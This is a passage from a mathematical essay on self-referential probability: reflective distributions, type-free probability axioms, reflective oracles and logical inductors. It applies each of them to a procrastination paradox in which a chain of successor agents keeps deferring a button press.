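*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* illustrates this error with an argument of Fallenstein's. The argument starts with a complete theory that describes Pr as coherent and reflective. We get an actual distribution from the theory by assigning each sentence the standard part of the value the theory gives to its probability, which is the real number infinitely close to that value. If the theory puts Pr(L(1)) an infinitesimal amount below 0.99, agent 1 presses in the theory. The standard part is 0.99, at which agent 1 waits, so an infinitesimal difference in probability reverses what the agent does.

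The derivation does not determine which of these two mistakes occurs. Each occurs in some reflective distribution, which one can show by applying the fixed-point argument of the 2013 theorem to a smaller set of distributions. In that argument, f(P) is the set of coherent distributions that give probability 1 to the correct description of P.

To handle the press by a nonstandard agent, we keep only the coherent distributions that give every L(k) probability 1 and every Press(k) probability 0. Averages and limits of such distributions have the same property, so the smaller set is also convex and compact. We still need to check that whenever P is in this set, f(P) contains a member of it.

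1. Take any finite part of the description of P. It mentions only finitely many sentences, so there is a large number K for which it says nothing about L(K).
2. Let Pr(L(K)) be 0 and let Pr(L(k)) be 1 for every other k. T has no axioms about Pr, so nothing forbids this.
3. Agent K now presses and no other agent does. So L(k) is true for all k below K, and Press(k) is false for all of them.
4. K can be as large as we like. By the compactness argument that produced nonstandard numbers, some model of T therefore satisfies the whole description of P, makes every L(k) true and makes every Press(k) false, for all ordinary k.
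5. The sentences true in that model define the required member of f(P).

The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then shows that the smaller set contains a reflective distribution. Agents that use this distribution never press the button. They are certain that some agent will press it, but for each particular agent, they are certain that it won't.

For the infinitesimal error, the proof uses only the coherent distributions that give every L(k) and every Press(k) probability 0.99. If P is one of these, any finite part of its description confines finitely many of the values Pr(L(k)) to intervals around 0.99. A model with every Pr(L(k)) slightly below 0.99, where all the agents press, satisfies that part, and so does one with every value exactly 0.99, where none does. By compactness again, the whole description has models of both kinds. Mixing the two resulting distributions,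 with weight 0.99 on the first and 0.01 on the second, gives a member of f(P) in the smaller set. The fixed-point theorem then gives a P in that set that belongs to f(P).

Changing the tie-breaking rule so that agents press when their probability is 0.99 or less would not guarantee that the button gets pressed. The agents would all press if P(L(k)) were exactly 0.99 for every k, but the first construction still works under the new rule because its agents give L(k) probability 1. The outcome would therefore depend on which reflective distribution the agents have, and the theorem that supplies the distribution doesn't specify which one it is.

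### Why P cannot find the mistake

The derivation is short, and T can express every notion in it, so why doesn't P reflect it? If it did, P would have to give L(0) probability 0.

P satisfies the reflection principle for each particular sentence, but to repeat the derivation for all agents at once, P would also need to accept the principle's general form. This is a single sentence R, which says that Pr is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence and all bounds. From R, T can prove by the same five lines that every Pr(L(n)) is at least 1 − ε. R therefore implies that no agent presses the button, so T proves "if R, then not L(0)".

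Because P is coherent, P(R) is at most the probability that L(0) is false, which the derivation showed is at most ε. The same P assigns probabilities to the sentences about one button with ε = 0.01, a second with ε = 0.001, a third with ε = 0.0001, and so on. R is the same sentence in every case, so its probability is below every positive number. The procrastination argument is therefore one proof that P must assign probability 0 to R, the sentence that describes how accurate P is about its own probabilities.

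Adding the true statement "no agent ever presses" to the axioms of T doesn't correct P either, because no reflective distribution over the enlarged theory exists. Every coherent distribution over that theory gives L(0) probability 0, but the derivation shows that a reflective distribution gives it at least 1 − ε. This doesn't conflict with the existence theorem, which allows no axioms about Pr, because "no agent ever presses" is implicitly an axiom about Pr.

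*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* includes among its open questions one from Christiano about which bad beliefs a system can avoid given coherence and reflection. Such a system cannot avoid confidence in L(0). In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that gaps in a distribution's knowledge of itself may not matter much as long as it does not dogmatically believe falsehoods about itself, because one can then condition it on true observations. L(0) is such a falsehood, since it is true only if some Pr(L(k)) is below 0.99, and none is. The first construction above gives a reflective distribution that assigns L(0) probability 1, so conditioning on its negation is undefined.

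### A tolerance that shrinks

A fixed tolerance allows every agent the same small amount of unfounded confidence, which might seem to be the problem. Suppose instead that agent n has tolerance 1/n, starting with agent 1. Agent 10 waits only if it gives L(10) probability 0.9 or more, agent 100 needs 0.99, and agent 1,000 needs 0.999. If all the agents shared a false confidence of 0.995, agent 201 would be the first to press, because it needs at least 1 − 1/201, or about 0.99502, to wait. The goal would then be met.

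However, the reflective distribution cannot have a shared confidence of 0.995. Suppose P(L(n)) is below 1 − 1/n for some n. P(L(n + 1)) is no larger than P(L(n)), and the threshold for agent n + 1 is higher, so P(L(n + 1)) is below 1 − 1/(n + 1). Reflection then gives Press(n + 1) probability 1, so P(L(n)) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, every P(L(n)) is at least 1 − 1/n.

Each L(n) is also at least as probable as every later one. P(L(2)) is therefore at least P(L(1,000)), which is at least 0.999, and at least P(L(1,000,000)), which is at least 0.999999. No number below 1 satisfies all such conditions, so P(L(2)) = 1, and the same holds for every other agent. Since 1 is never below 1 − 1/n, nobody presses. Under the stricter standard, the agents are certain of a false belief that they previously held with probability 0.99.

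P(L(k)) = 1 is strictly above 1 − 1/k for every k, so the boundary case no longer arises and reflection gives every Press(k) probability 0. The mistake is therefore in P's confidence that the button will be pressed, which rests entirely on a press by an agent with a nonstandard number.

The rate at which the tolerance shrinks makes no difference to this. Step 2 of the original derivation works as long as the tolerance never rises from one agent to the next, and the certainty follows whenever the tolerance approaches 0. The step can fail if the tolerance rises, for example if agent 0 has tolerance 0.01 and every later agent has tolerance 0.5. A reflective distribution can then give every L(k) probability 0.7, which is too low for agent 0 but high enough for the others, so agent 0 presses. But another reflective distribution for the same agents gives every L(k) probability 1, and then agent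 0 waits like all the others.

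## Attempts to repair the self-describing distribution

One reflective distribution gives probability 1 to "some agent presses" and probability 0 to each particular agent pressing. A countably additive distribution cannot do both, so the natural repair is to require P to be countably additive.

### Requiring countable additivity

No coherent reflective distribution can meet this requirement. The sentence G, which T proves equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2", shows why.

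1. By the liar calculation, coherence and reflection force P(G) = 1/2.
2. For every positive whole number k, the reflection principle gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) > 1/2 − 1/k". P is certain, for example, that Pr(G) is above 0.4 and that it is above 0.499. So "Pr(G) ≤ 1/2 − 1/k" has probability 0 for every k.
3. Finitely many zeros add up to zero, so "Pr(G) ≤ 1/2 − 1/j for some j up to k" also has probability 0 for every k, and the limit as k grows is 0.
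4. Countable additivity then gives probability 0 to "Pr(G) ≤ 1/2 − 1/j for some j".
5. T proves that any number below 1/2 is below it by at least 1/j for some whole number j. The sentence in line 4 is therefore equivalent to G, so P(G) = 0, which contradicts line 1.

The button problem gives a second proof that reflective distributions cannot be countably additive. If agent n has tolerance 1/n, every reflective distribution gives each L(n) probability 1 and each Press(n) probability 0, but countable additivity would then require P(L(1)) to be 0. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves a stronger claim, made earlier by a reader of the 2013 announcement, that these distributions give weight only to nonstandard models. The same post builds a finitely additive measure that satisfies a modified reflection principle.

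One possible repair is to require countable additivity only for sentences that don't mention Pr. Such reflective distributions exist. The 2013 existence theorem works for any consistent T without axioms about Pr, so we can let T contain every true sentence of arithmetic. P then gives each of these sentences probability 1, which makes it countably additive for sentences that don't mention Pr. But the derivation in the last section covers every reflective distribution, so the agents still wait for ever. L(n) is a claim about Pr, and the true sentences of arithmetic don't settle it.

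The 2013 draft that MIRI published describes the loss from leaving some sentences with probabilities between 0 and 1 as very small. Losing countable additivity is a bigger sacrifice, though some probability theorists have made it willingly. Howson's *Beyond Finite Additivity* recounts that Bruno de Finetti rejected the rule because it forbids a fair lottery with infinitely many numbered tickets. If every ticket has the same positive chance, the chances add up to more than 1, so each ticket must have probability 0, although some ticket is certain to win. P's beliefs about which agent presses first can have exactly this form, but nothing guarantees that an agent presses, whereas the lottery's draw guarantees a winner.

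Defenders of countable additivity use a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone with certain probabilities will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent is certain that somebody will press but gives each particular agent probability 0. It will pay 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 if anyone presses. It will also give away one ticket for each agent k that pays 1 if agent k is the first to press. If agent 40 presses first, the betting agent collects 1 and pays out 1, and if nobody presses, it collects and pays out nothing, so either way it loses 0.99. The argument requires infinitely many bets, which makes it less compelling than the usual Dutch books.

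Howson reports that Lester Dubins found a strongly paradoxical consequence of rejecting countable additivity, and that a much weaker rule is enough to block it. Howson defends the weaker rule, which also forbids de Finetti's lottery, and leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity. Since the reflective distribution can spread its probabilities over the agents just as the lottery does over its tickets, a rule that forbids the lottery seems to count against such a distribution too.

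### Letting the system believe its own reflection rule

The reflection principle describes P from outside, so researchers call it outer reflection. Inner reflection is its general form, stated in P's own language. The procrastination argument shows that P must assign probability 0 to R, the sentence from the last section that combines inner reflection with the claim that Pr is coherent.

Researchers working with Christiano and Fallenstein hoped to build a probabilistic logic that gave its own reflection principle, R, a positive probability. Even a small one would have been useful, because the system could then condition on R, gain reflective power, and repeat the process. They found that no coherent distribution that obeys outer reflection can give R positive probability, and their proof doesn't involve agents.

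Suppose P(R) = 0.02. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence J that T proves equivalent to "Pr(J) < 0.99".

1. Suppose R and J are both true. By J, Pr(J) is below 0.99.
2. By R, the reflection principle holds for Pr, so Pr gives probability 1 to "Pr(J) < 0.99". Since R also makes Pr coherent, Pr(J) = 1, which contradicts line 1.
3. T can carry out this argument, so T proves "if R, then not J". By coherence, P(J) is at most 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.
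4. Since 0.98 is below 0.99, outer reflection gives probability 1 to "Pr(J) < 0.99". Then P(J) = 1, which contradicts line 3.

For any other positive value of P(R), a threshold between 1 − P(R) and 1 gives the same contradiction. J resembles the threshold rule without the chain of agents.

The researchers also made two claims without writing up the proofs. One is that a coherent distribution can both obey outer reflection and be certain of its own coherence. This is plausible because "Pr is coherent" is true of every coherent distribution, so it shouldn't conflict with an accurate description of P.

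The other claim is that a coherent distribution can be certain of R if it gives up outer reflection. When T is Peano arithmetic, we can construct such a distribution P from a model that consists of the ordinary whole numbers, with the symbol Pr standing for a reflective distribution Q, which the 2013 theorem supplies. R is true in this model because Q is coherent and reflective. P gives probability 1 to every sentence true in the model and 0 to every other, so it is coherent and certain of R, but the distribution it describes is Q. For example, P is certain that Pr(G) = 1/2, while its own value for G is 0.

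This P correctly gives L(0) probability 0, because the agents in the model use Q, and agents that use Q never press the button. But it can do so only because it describes a distribution other than itself, much as logicians use richer languages to describe truth in poorer ones. It gives an agent no way to trust a successor that reasons exactly as the agent does.

To try to break the procrastination argument, a commenter on the impossibility proof proposed an inner reflection principle with a margin of error. If Pr(φ) lies between a and b, then Pr need only assign probability 1 to the claim that Pr(φ) lies between a − δ and b + δ, for some fixed margin δ. A reply showed that if this probability need only exceed 1 − δ, then P already gives probability 1 to each individual instance of the principle.

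Suppose P gave an instance probability less than 1. Then P would give positive probability to "Pr(φ) is between a and b, and Pr gives probability at most 1 − δ to Pr(φ) being in the wider interval". By the converse of the reflection principle, P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive, and therefore strictly inside the wider interval. By reflection, P gives probability 1 to Pr(φ) being in the wider interval. By reflection again, P gives probability 1 to Pr giving that statement probability more than 1 − δ. P would therefore give the failure probability 0, a contradiction.

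The researchers wanted one sentence covering all φ, a and b, but the discussion of whether this is possible is tentative. The same reply mentioned a proof by Christiano that it is impossible for small margins, but its writer did not remember the details. A further comment suggested building a liar sentence from a Lipschitz function without an approximate fixed point. A Lipschitz function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. On the interval from 0 to 1, every such function has a fixed point. On an infinite list of values, some Lipschitz functions shift every possible input by at least a fixed amount, so sentences that encode such a function might force an error larger than the margin.

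The commenter asked someone to check the argument and warned that it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. Someone else asked whether the margin could vary with φ. According to the reply, this might work if the margin for the liar sentence were small enough, but nobody offered a rule for choosing the margins.

Even if one of these inner principles worked, the agents still wouldn't press, because the derivation in the last section uses only outer reflection. The margin can affect the button only if it is added to the outer rule. Suppose ε = 0.01 and P need only be certain of its own values to within 0.005. The derivation then shows that every P(L(n)) is at least 0.985, instead of 0.99. P can therefore give every L(n) probability 0.987, at which every agent presses, and the earlier fixed-point argument shows that such a distribution exists. But any distribution that obeys the strict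 rule also obeys the looser one, so the distributions under which nobody presses are still allowed.

Another relaxation, expectation reflection, requires P's average estimate of its own value to be correct, but P doesn't have to be certain that the value is close to that average. For G, P could put half its weight on Pr(G) = 0.2 and half on Pr(G) = 0.8. G is true in the first half and false in the second, so P(G) is 0.5, which is also the average. Christiano had asked whether a distribution could satisfy a reflection principle and be certain that it does. A later proof showed that this is possible for expectation reflection, for some definable quantities.

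This rule breaks the derivation at step 3. Suppose P(L(1)) = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. P's average estimate of Pr(L(1)) is 0.9, so the probability that Pr(L(1)) is 0.99 or more is at most 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. Agent 1 therefore presses with probability at least 0.09. Under the strict rule, the same doubt made it certain that agent 1 would press, which pushed P(L(0)) up to 1. Here agent 0 can remain doubtful, so it can press. But the rule again permits pressing without requiring it, because every strictly reflective distribution also has the right averages.

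### Type-free theories of probability

Philosophers have approached self-referential probability from the study of the liar paradox. They call a theory type-free if its probability symbol applies to sentences containing that symbol. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (2024), cited earlier as a 2022 preprint, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb start from axioms for Pr instead of constructing a distribution. They keep the rule of necessitation, which lets the theory conclude Pr(φ) = 1 once it has proved φ. They reject factivity, the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true, because the two together lead to a contradiction.

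Of the two main systems, RKf requires only finite additivity, while RKσ has countable additivity as an axiom. RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each particular number, that this number lacks it.

Cieśliński and colleagues adapt an argument that Vann McGee used for theories of truth, applying it to probability. For any sentence M, let M₁ be "Pr(M) = 1", M₂ be "Pr(M₁) = 1", and so on. By the diagonal lemma, there is an M equivalent to "some Mₙ is false".

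1. Suppose M is false. Then every Mₙ is true.
2. M₁ gives M probability 1. Each later sentence in the sequence gives the one before it probability 1, so "Mₙ is false" has probability 0 for every n.
3. By countable additivity, "some Mₙ is false" has probability 0. But this sentence is equivalent to M, which has probability 1. The contradiction proves M.
4. By necessitation, RKσ proves M₁, then M₂, and so on without end. It has also proved that some Mₙ is false.

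The false Mₙ must have a nonstandard number, like the button-pressing agent in the last section. An axiom of countable additivity doesn't exclude nonstandard numbers, because in a nonstandard model its limit also runs over them. An agent that reasons in RKσ can't rely on the theory's claims that something happens eventually. Cieśliński and colleagues consider ω-inconsistency almost as bad as plain inconsistency and recommend RKf.

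RKf's theorems can all be true of the ordinary numbers, but the axioms don't settle what the agents do. To find an interpretation of Pr that makes the axioms true, *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* starts by assuming that no sentence is true, then repeatedly re-evaluates every sentence using the previous result. It keeps the values that settle and completes the rest in any consistent way. The sentences L(n) never settle, so the completion can make them all false or all true, and RKf holds either way. If they are all false, Pr gives each of them probability 0 and every agent presses. If they are all true, Pr gives each of them probability 1 and nobody presses.

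RKf also conflicts with rules for deferring to successors. Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agent's present probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be a, should be a. Critics object that someone who expects to take a drug that makes people confident they can fly shouldn't trust that confidence.

Van Fraassen thought the rule was uncontroversial when the two times are the same. The preprint shows that even this version is inconsistent as an axiom of RKf. The proof again uses the sentence λ, which denies that it has probability 1. Conditional on Pr(λ) = 1, the rule gives λ probability 1, but λ is false in that case. The statement Pr(λ) = 1 must therefore have probability 0. Since this statement is equivalent to the negation of λ, the theory proves Pr(λ) = 1. By necessitation, the statement then has probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability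 0.

Catrin Campbell-Moore studied a version with ranges of values, which also fails. Adding the axiom that everything the theory proves has probability 1 fails too. A theory with that axiom also proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so it would prove its own consistency, as would a theory with the principle of trust. The Löbian obstacle therefore returns for an agent that wants a general assurance that its successor's theorems are certain.

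These failures depend on making the rules axioms, to which the theory must then assign probability 1 by necessitation. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that a rule that isn't an axiom can still hold in a particular model of RKf, a distinction much like the one between outer and inner reflection. One rule they can add is that if the statement "φ has probability 1" itself has probability 1, then φ has probability 1. An agent that is certain its successor is certain can therefore share that certainty, but the rule doesn't cover a successor that is only 99 per cent confident.

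Dutch book arguments also support deferring to one's later probabilities, but critics object that these arguments assume agents are certain of their own probabilities. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) conclude that the answer to this objection depends on whether an agent without such certainty is known to act reliably on its probabilities. The button problem meets this condition because T contains the rule that every agent follows.

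Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) lets a sentence's probability be a range instead of a single number. It extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages. Sentences without Pr get their values first. These values settle some sentences about probabilities, which settle others, until nothing changes. Some sentences never get a value. For a sentence such as G, the construction may establish only that its probability lies between 0 and 1.

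This approach recovers two principles that fail for Christiano's distribution. If the underlying probabilities are countably additive, a suitable form of countable additivity holds for the whole language. Introspection, the rule that P is certain of its own values, is also consistent when stated with a truth predicate. Roughly, if it is true that φ has probability at least a, then it is certain that φ has probability at least a. However, probability no longer follows classical logic. In Campbell-Moore's doctoral thesis *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), which expands this work, even "λ or not λ" can lack probability 1 if λ is a liar sentence.

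Suppose each agent uses these ranges and waits only if the lower end of its range for L(n) is at least 0.99. If agent 5 is a simple machine that always presses, the first stage makes L(0) to L(4) true, so agents 0 to 4 correctly wait. If every agent follows the rule, no stage ever settles any L(n), because each depends on later sentences. Each range remains the full interval from 0 to 1, so agent 0 presses.

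The construction therefore distinguishes justified delegation from circular delegation, which none of the reflective distributions could do. But agent 0 has no confidence that agent 1 would press, although agent 1 follows the same rule and would. Agent 0 can trust only successors whose behavior the stages can settle, so on this task it can't trust an equal. A variant in the thesis represents an agent's beliefs as a set of probability functions, as theorists of imprecise probability do. This leaves the agent without a single number to compare with 0.99, so the threshold rule again needs an extra convention.

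Another approach keeps both classical logic and ordinary probability but gives up on a single correct interpretation of Pr. It starts with a guess at the interpretation, evaluates all the sentences, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats this indefinitely. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) describes how "0 = 0" settles on true in this process while the liar sentence keeps switching.

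Campbell-Moore considers a version in which a sentence's probability at each stage is the share of earlier stages at which it was true. Suppose ε is 0.01 and every L(n) starts with probability 0.

1. At the first stage, all the agents press, so every L(n) is true and its probability becomes 1.
2. At the second stage, nobody presses, every L(n) is false, and its probability drops to 1/2.
3. The agents then press at every stage until the share reaches 0.99, after 100 stages. They wait for one stage, which brings the share down to 99/101, and start pressing again.
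4. From then on they wait at one stage in every hundred, and the share converges to 0.99.

If we continue the process past all the finite stages and give each L(n) the limit of its shares, each L(n) has probability exactly 0.99. This isn't below the threshold, so nobody presses at this stage. The sentence "agent 1 presses" also has probability 0.99, because the agents pressed at 99 per cent of the finite stages. These values are the same as those of the reflective distribution in the last section, which was wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal amount. An agent would need to know which stage to act on, and the thesis acknowledges that singling out any interpretation as correct is problematic.

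In the same thesis, Campbell-Moore also questions whether an agent should act on such probabilities at all. In an example adapted from Hilary Greaves, Alice will be promoted exactly if her degree of belief that she will be is below 1/2. If her degree of belief is 0.6, she will pay 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if she is promoted, and she will lose the bet. If it is 0.4, she will sell the same bet for 0.4, be promoted and have to pay out 1. A bookmaker who knows the arrangement can make her lose at least 0.5 whatever she believes. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases an agent should not bet with its degrees of belief. Agents following the threshold rule do bet this way, since waiting is a bet on L(n) at the agent's own probability, and whether L(n) is true depends on what agents with the same probabilities do.

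## Reflective oracles and the same button

When agents' best choices depend on how others predict them, game theory usually lets them choose at random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so a player whose choice the other can predict will lose. In the only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone), both players toss a fair coin. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used randomness in the same way to let programs query an oracle about one another.

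### A device for questions about programs

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and call the oracle itself. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and O(M, p) is the answer.

1. If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1.
2. If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is 0.
3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

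The random answers to separate calls are independent. The basic definition covers only programs that output 0 or 1 and halt with probability 1.

The third rule handles the liar paradox. Let M be the program that calls O(M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. As with the sentence G, any probability other than 1/2 leads to a contradiction, so the oracle must answer 1 exactly half the time. The reflective distribution had an infinitesimal uncertainty about the value it assigned to G, but M's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2. That probability comes from ordinary random events, so it obeys countable additivity, which no reflective distribution can.

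The oracle grew out of Christiano's distribution. Benya Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) first proposed a version in logic. Christiano commented that few readers would follow it in that form and suggested a presentation closer to computer science, which he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and later worked out with Jessica Taylor. The version based on programs covers much less. Christiano's P assigns a probability to every sentence, including L(0), which is about infinitely many agents, while an oracle covers a sentence only if some program's output stands in for it.

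Fallenstein and colleagues use the same infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem that supplied P to prove that reflective oracles exist. The second part of their theorem matters for the button. For any set of questions and any choice of answers to them, some oracle gives those answers and obeys the three rules on all other questions.

### Taylor's two programs

Taylor used such an oracle to state the button problem without any logic. Each agent gets a reward of 1 if it or a later agent presses, and there is no penalty for pressing. Program A(i) outputs 1 if agent i presses and 0 if it waits. Program B(i) is meant to output 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Let a(i) and b(i) be the probabilities that A(i) and B(i) output 1.

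A(i) queries O(B(i+1), 1) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If b(i+1) is below 1, the oracle must answer 0, so agent i presses. If b(i+1) is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer, so agent i may or may not press.

An agent that maximizes its expected payoff should behave this way. In Fallenstein and colleagues' construction, such an agent asks the oracle whether a test program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. That probability is (1 + d)/2, where d is the expected payoff of the first action minus that of the second. Here the first action is pressing, which is worth 1, and the second is waiting, which is worth b(i+1). If b(i+1) is 0.8, the probability is 0.6 and the agent presses. If b(i+1) is 1, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way.

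B(i) is harder to write because it can't run A(i) and then B(i+1). B(i+1) would run B(i+2), and so on without end. Let Q(i) be the program that runs A(i) and B(i+1) and outputs 1 if either of them does. B(i) asks the oracle about Q(i) instead of running it, and outputs 1 with the same probability as Q(i), as follows.

1. Ask whether Q(i) outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and toss a fair coin.
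2. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
3. On tails, ask again with a threshold of 3/4 if the answer was 1, or 1/4 if it was 0, and continue to halve the interval in this way.

Suppose Q(i)'s probability is 0.7. The oracle answers 1, 0, 1 and 1 for thresholds 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. B(i) therefore outputs 1 within the first four rounds with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875, and later rounds bring the total to 0.7. Each round ends the program with probability 1/2, so B(i) halts with probability 1 whatever the oracle answers.

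Since the calls are independent, b(i) = a(i) + (1 − a(i)) × b(i+1). It follows that every b(i) is 1.

1. Suppose b(i) is below 1 for some i.
2. By the equation, b(i+1) is at most b(i), so it is below 1 too.
3. Agent i must then press, so a(i) = 1.
4. By the equation, b(i) = 1, which contradicts line 1.

Once every b(i) is 1, the equation becomes 1 = a(i) + (1 − a(i)), which holds for any a(i). The agents' rule adds no restriction, because every agent faces a tie. We can therefore give each agent any probability of pressing and answer all questions about the programs A(i), B(i) and Q(i) accordingly. These programs query the oracle only about one another, so the second part of the existence theorem extends the answers to a full reflective oracle without changing what the agents do.

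Every b(i) is 1 in all of the following cases. All the agents may press, or none may. If each presses with probability 0.1, somebody presses with probability 1. If agents 0, 1, 2 and so on press with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the chance that anyone ever presses is about 0.42.

### Forced and permitted waiting

The proof that every b(i) is 1 closely follows the derivation for the reflective distribution. Both proofs show that every agent is certain when pressing has no cost. Under the threshold rule, an agent that is certain waits, so nobody presses. Taylor's agents treat certainty as a tie, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't specify how to break it, so never pressing is possible but not required.

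A penalty for pressing removes most of this freedom. Suppose the penalty is ε = 0.01. Then agent i presses if b(i+1) is below 0.99, waits if it is above 0.99, and leaves the decision to the oracle if it is exactly 0.99.

1. No b(i) can be below 0.99. Otherwise b(i+1) would be below 0.99 too, agent i would press, and b(i) would be 1.
2. If b(i+1) is above 0.99, agent i waits, and b(i) equals b(i+1).
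3. If b(i+1) is exactly 0.99 and agent i presses with a positive probability r, then b(i) is 0.99 + 0.01r. This is above 0.99, so by line 2 all earlier agents wait.

At most one agent can therefore have any chance of pressing. For example, agent 7 may press for certain, with b(0) to b(7) at 1 and all later values at 0.99. Agents 0 to 6 are then right to wait. But the definition also permits every b(i) to be 0.995, in which case nobody presses.

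The remaining difference from the reflective distribution is again at the tie. Agents that use P can follow a rule of waiting when the probability is exactly 0.99. An oracle agent cannot, because it cannot detect a tie. The oracle may give the same answer there as it would if the probability were slightly lower.

### A recursion with no base case

Unlike most recursive definitions, B(i) has no base case, where the answer comes directly and not from another call. If agents 0 to 99 all wait, the equation gives b(0) = b(100), which depends on agent 100 and b(101). If nobody ever presses, the equation requires only that all the values be equal, so a common value of 0.3 or 0 would satisfy it. But under their rule the agents would press at any value below 1, which leaves only 1.

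The oracle's answers about B(1) are true even when nobody presses the button. B(1) always outputs 1, because it queries the oracle about Q(1), receives the answer 1, and outputs it. Q(1) outputs 1 because B(2) does, and so on. The reflective distribution gave high probability to a false sentence, whereas here the mistake is to take B(1)'s output to mean that somebody presses.

In Taylor's version, the button would be pressed with probability 1 if the agents could use the true chance of a later press. Let t(i) be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses. If some t(i+1) were below 1, all later values would also be below 1, because fewer agents remain. Agent i and everyone after it would then press, making t(i+1) equal to 1, which is a contradiction. Every t(i) must therefore be 1.

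One could try to compute the true chance of a press with a program S(i) that checks agents i, i+1, i+2 and so on, and outputs 1 when it finds a press. But if nobody presses, S(i) runs forever, so the basic definition of a reflective oracle doesn't apply to it. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the definition to such programs. For a program M, the oracle then answers as if M output 1 with some probability between its real chance of outputting 1 and its real chance of not outputting 0. For a search that never ends, this range is 0 to 1. The oracle may treat every S(i) as certain to output 1 and break every tie in favor of waiting, so the agents can again wait forever.

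The existence proof shows why the extension leaves so much freedom. It gives each program a value that must agree with the program's next step. A program about to toss a fair coin gets the average of the values for the two results, and a program that halts gets its output. A program that loops forever has no output to fix its value, so any constant value will do. In the same way, b(i) could be any constant when every agent waited.

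An earlier version of the oracle was stricter about such programs. According to Taylor (2015), in *Forum Digest*, it answered 0 about any program that fails to halt under at least one possible oracle. S(i) is such a program, because an oracle that made all the agents wait would keep it searching forever. Agents that ask about S(i+1) would get the answer 0, so they would all press.

Under the strict version, as with Campbell-Moore's ranges, an agent can't rely on a successor that follows the same rule. The strict version also makes no difference to Taylor's B(i), which always halts. Fallenstein replaced the strict version with one that leaves the oracle's behavior on non-halting programs partly open. This made it much simpler to define Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing all possible programs.

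In the discussion of Taylor's construction, one commenter traced the paradox to a missing base case in the inductive argument that some later agent will press the button. The commenter pointed out that this can happen only if the relation between agents and successors is not well-founded, meaning that the chain of successors can go on forever. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds a well-founded order into the chain, some agent eventually presses the button.

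This diagnosis fits the oracle version exactly. For agents that reason by proof, the inductive step is less clearly at fault, since it is valid in a theory that trusts its own proofs, and the error lies in that trust. Building in a well-founded order can also leave an agent unable to approve any successor, as happened to the last agent in the stack of seven theories.

Another commenter doubted that the paradox pointed to a real problem, because many systems of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems. Taylor agreed that the paradox comes from infinite buck-passing and thought that payoffs that depend little on very late actions might avoid it. But she wanted an endless sequence of AIs in which each one trusts the next. She said that agents that press the button are easy to build but lack this trust.

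### Which solution the oracle supplies

Oracles normally have to choose among several solutions. Fallenstein and colleagues show that, in a game with finitely many players, agents that consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Never pressing, however, is not a Nash equilibrium of the button game, because if everyone else waits, agent 0 gets 0 by waiting and 1 by pressing. It is among the solutions only because the agents calculate their payoffs using B(i), which has the wrong value.

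*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the definition leaves the choice open. It describes a reflective oracle as selecting one fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another. It shows that, for any set of programs that query the oracle only about each other, any consistent set of answers extends to a full reflective oracle. The missing probabilities of a program that never halts can be filled in arbitrarily.

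Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Such an oracle would give the button agents a definite behavior, but the definition of a reflective oracle gives no reason to expect them to press. Wyeth and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for agents with discounted rewards, but their theorem doesn't cover a button that is worth the same whenever somebody presses it.

All of these results require the agents to consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate players. They consider it more reasonable for an agent that predicts its own behavior, or perhaps for parts of a single system. A chain of successors that share their predecessors' design is close to that case. But a shared oracle only ensures that the agents agree on a solution, and that solution can be the one in which no agent presses the button.

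## What a logical inductor does with an open-ended button

A logical inductor is a program that publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a theory T on days 1, 2, 3 and so on. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so the price works as a probability. By definition, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. *Logical Induction* constructs such a program, which simulates a market of traders with limited budgets and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades can gain almost nothing. The paper also derives many properties from the definition alone. A few of its theorems together determine whether the agents go on pressing the button, though none is about the button itself.

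Suppose agent n acts on day n and all the agents consult the same inductor. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day n. Agent n presses if and only if Pₙ(L(n)) is below 1 − ε. L(n) is then a claim about the prices of the sentences L(m) for m > n, and the diagonal lemma again lets us define these sentences despite the circularity.

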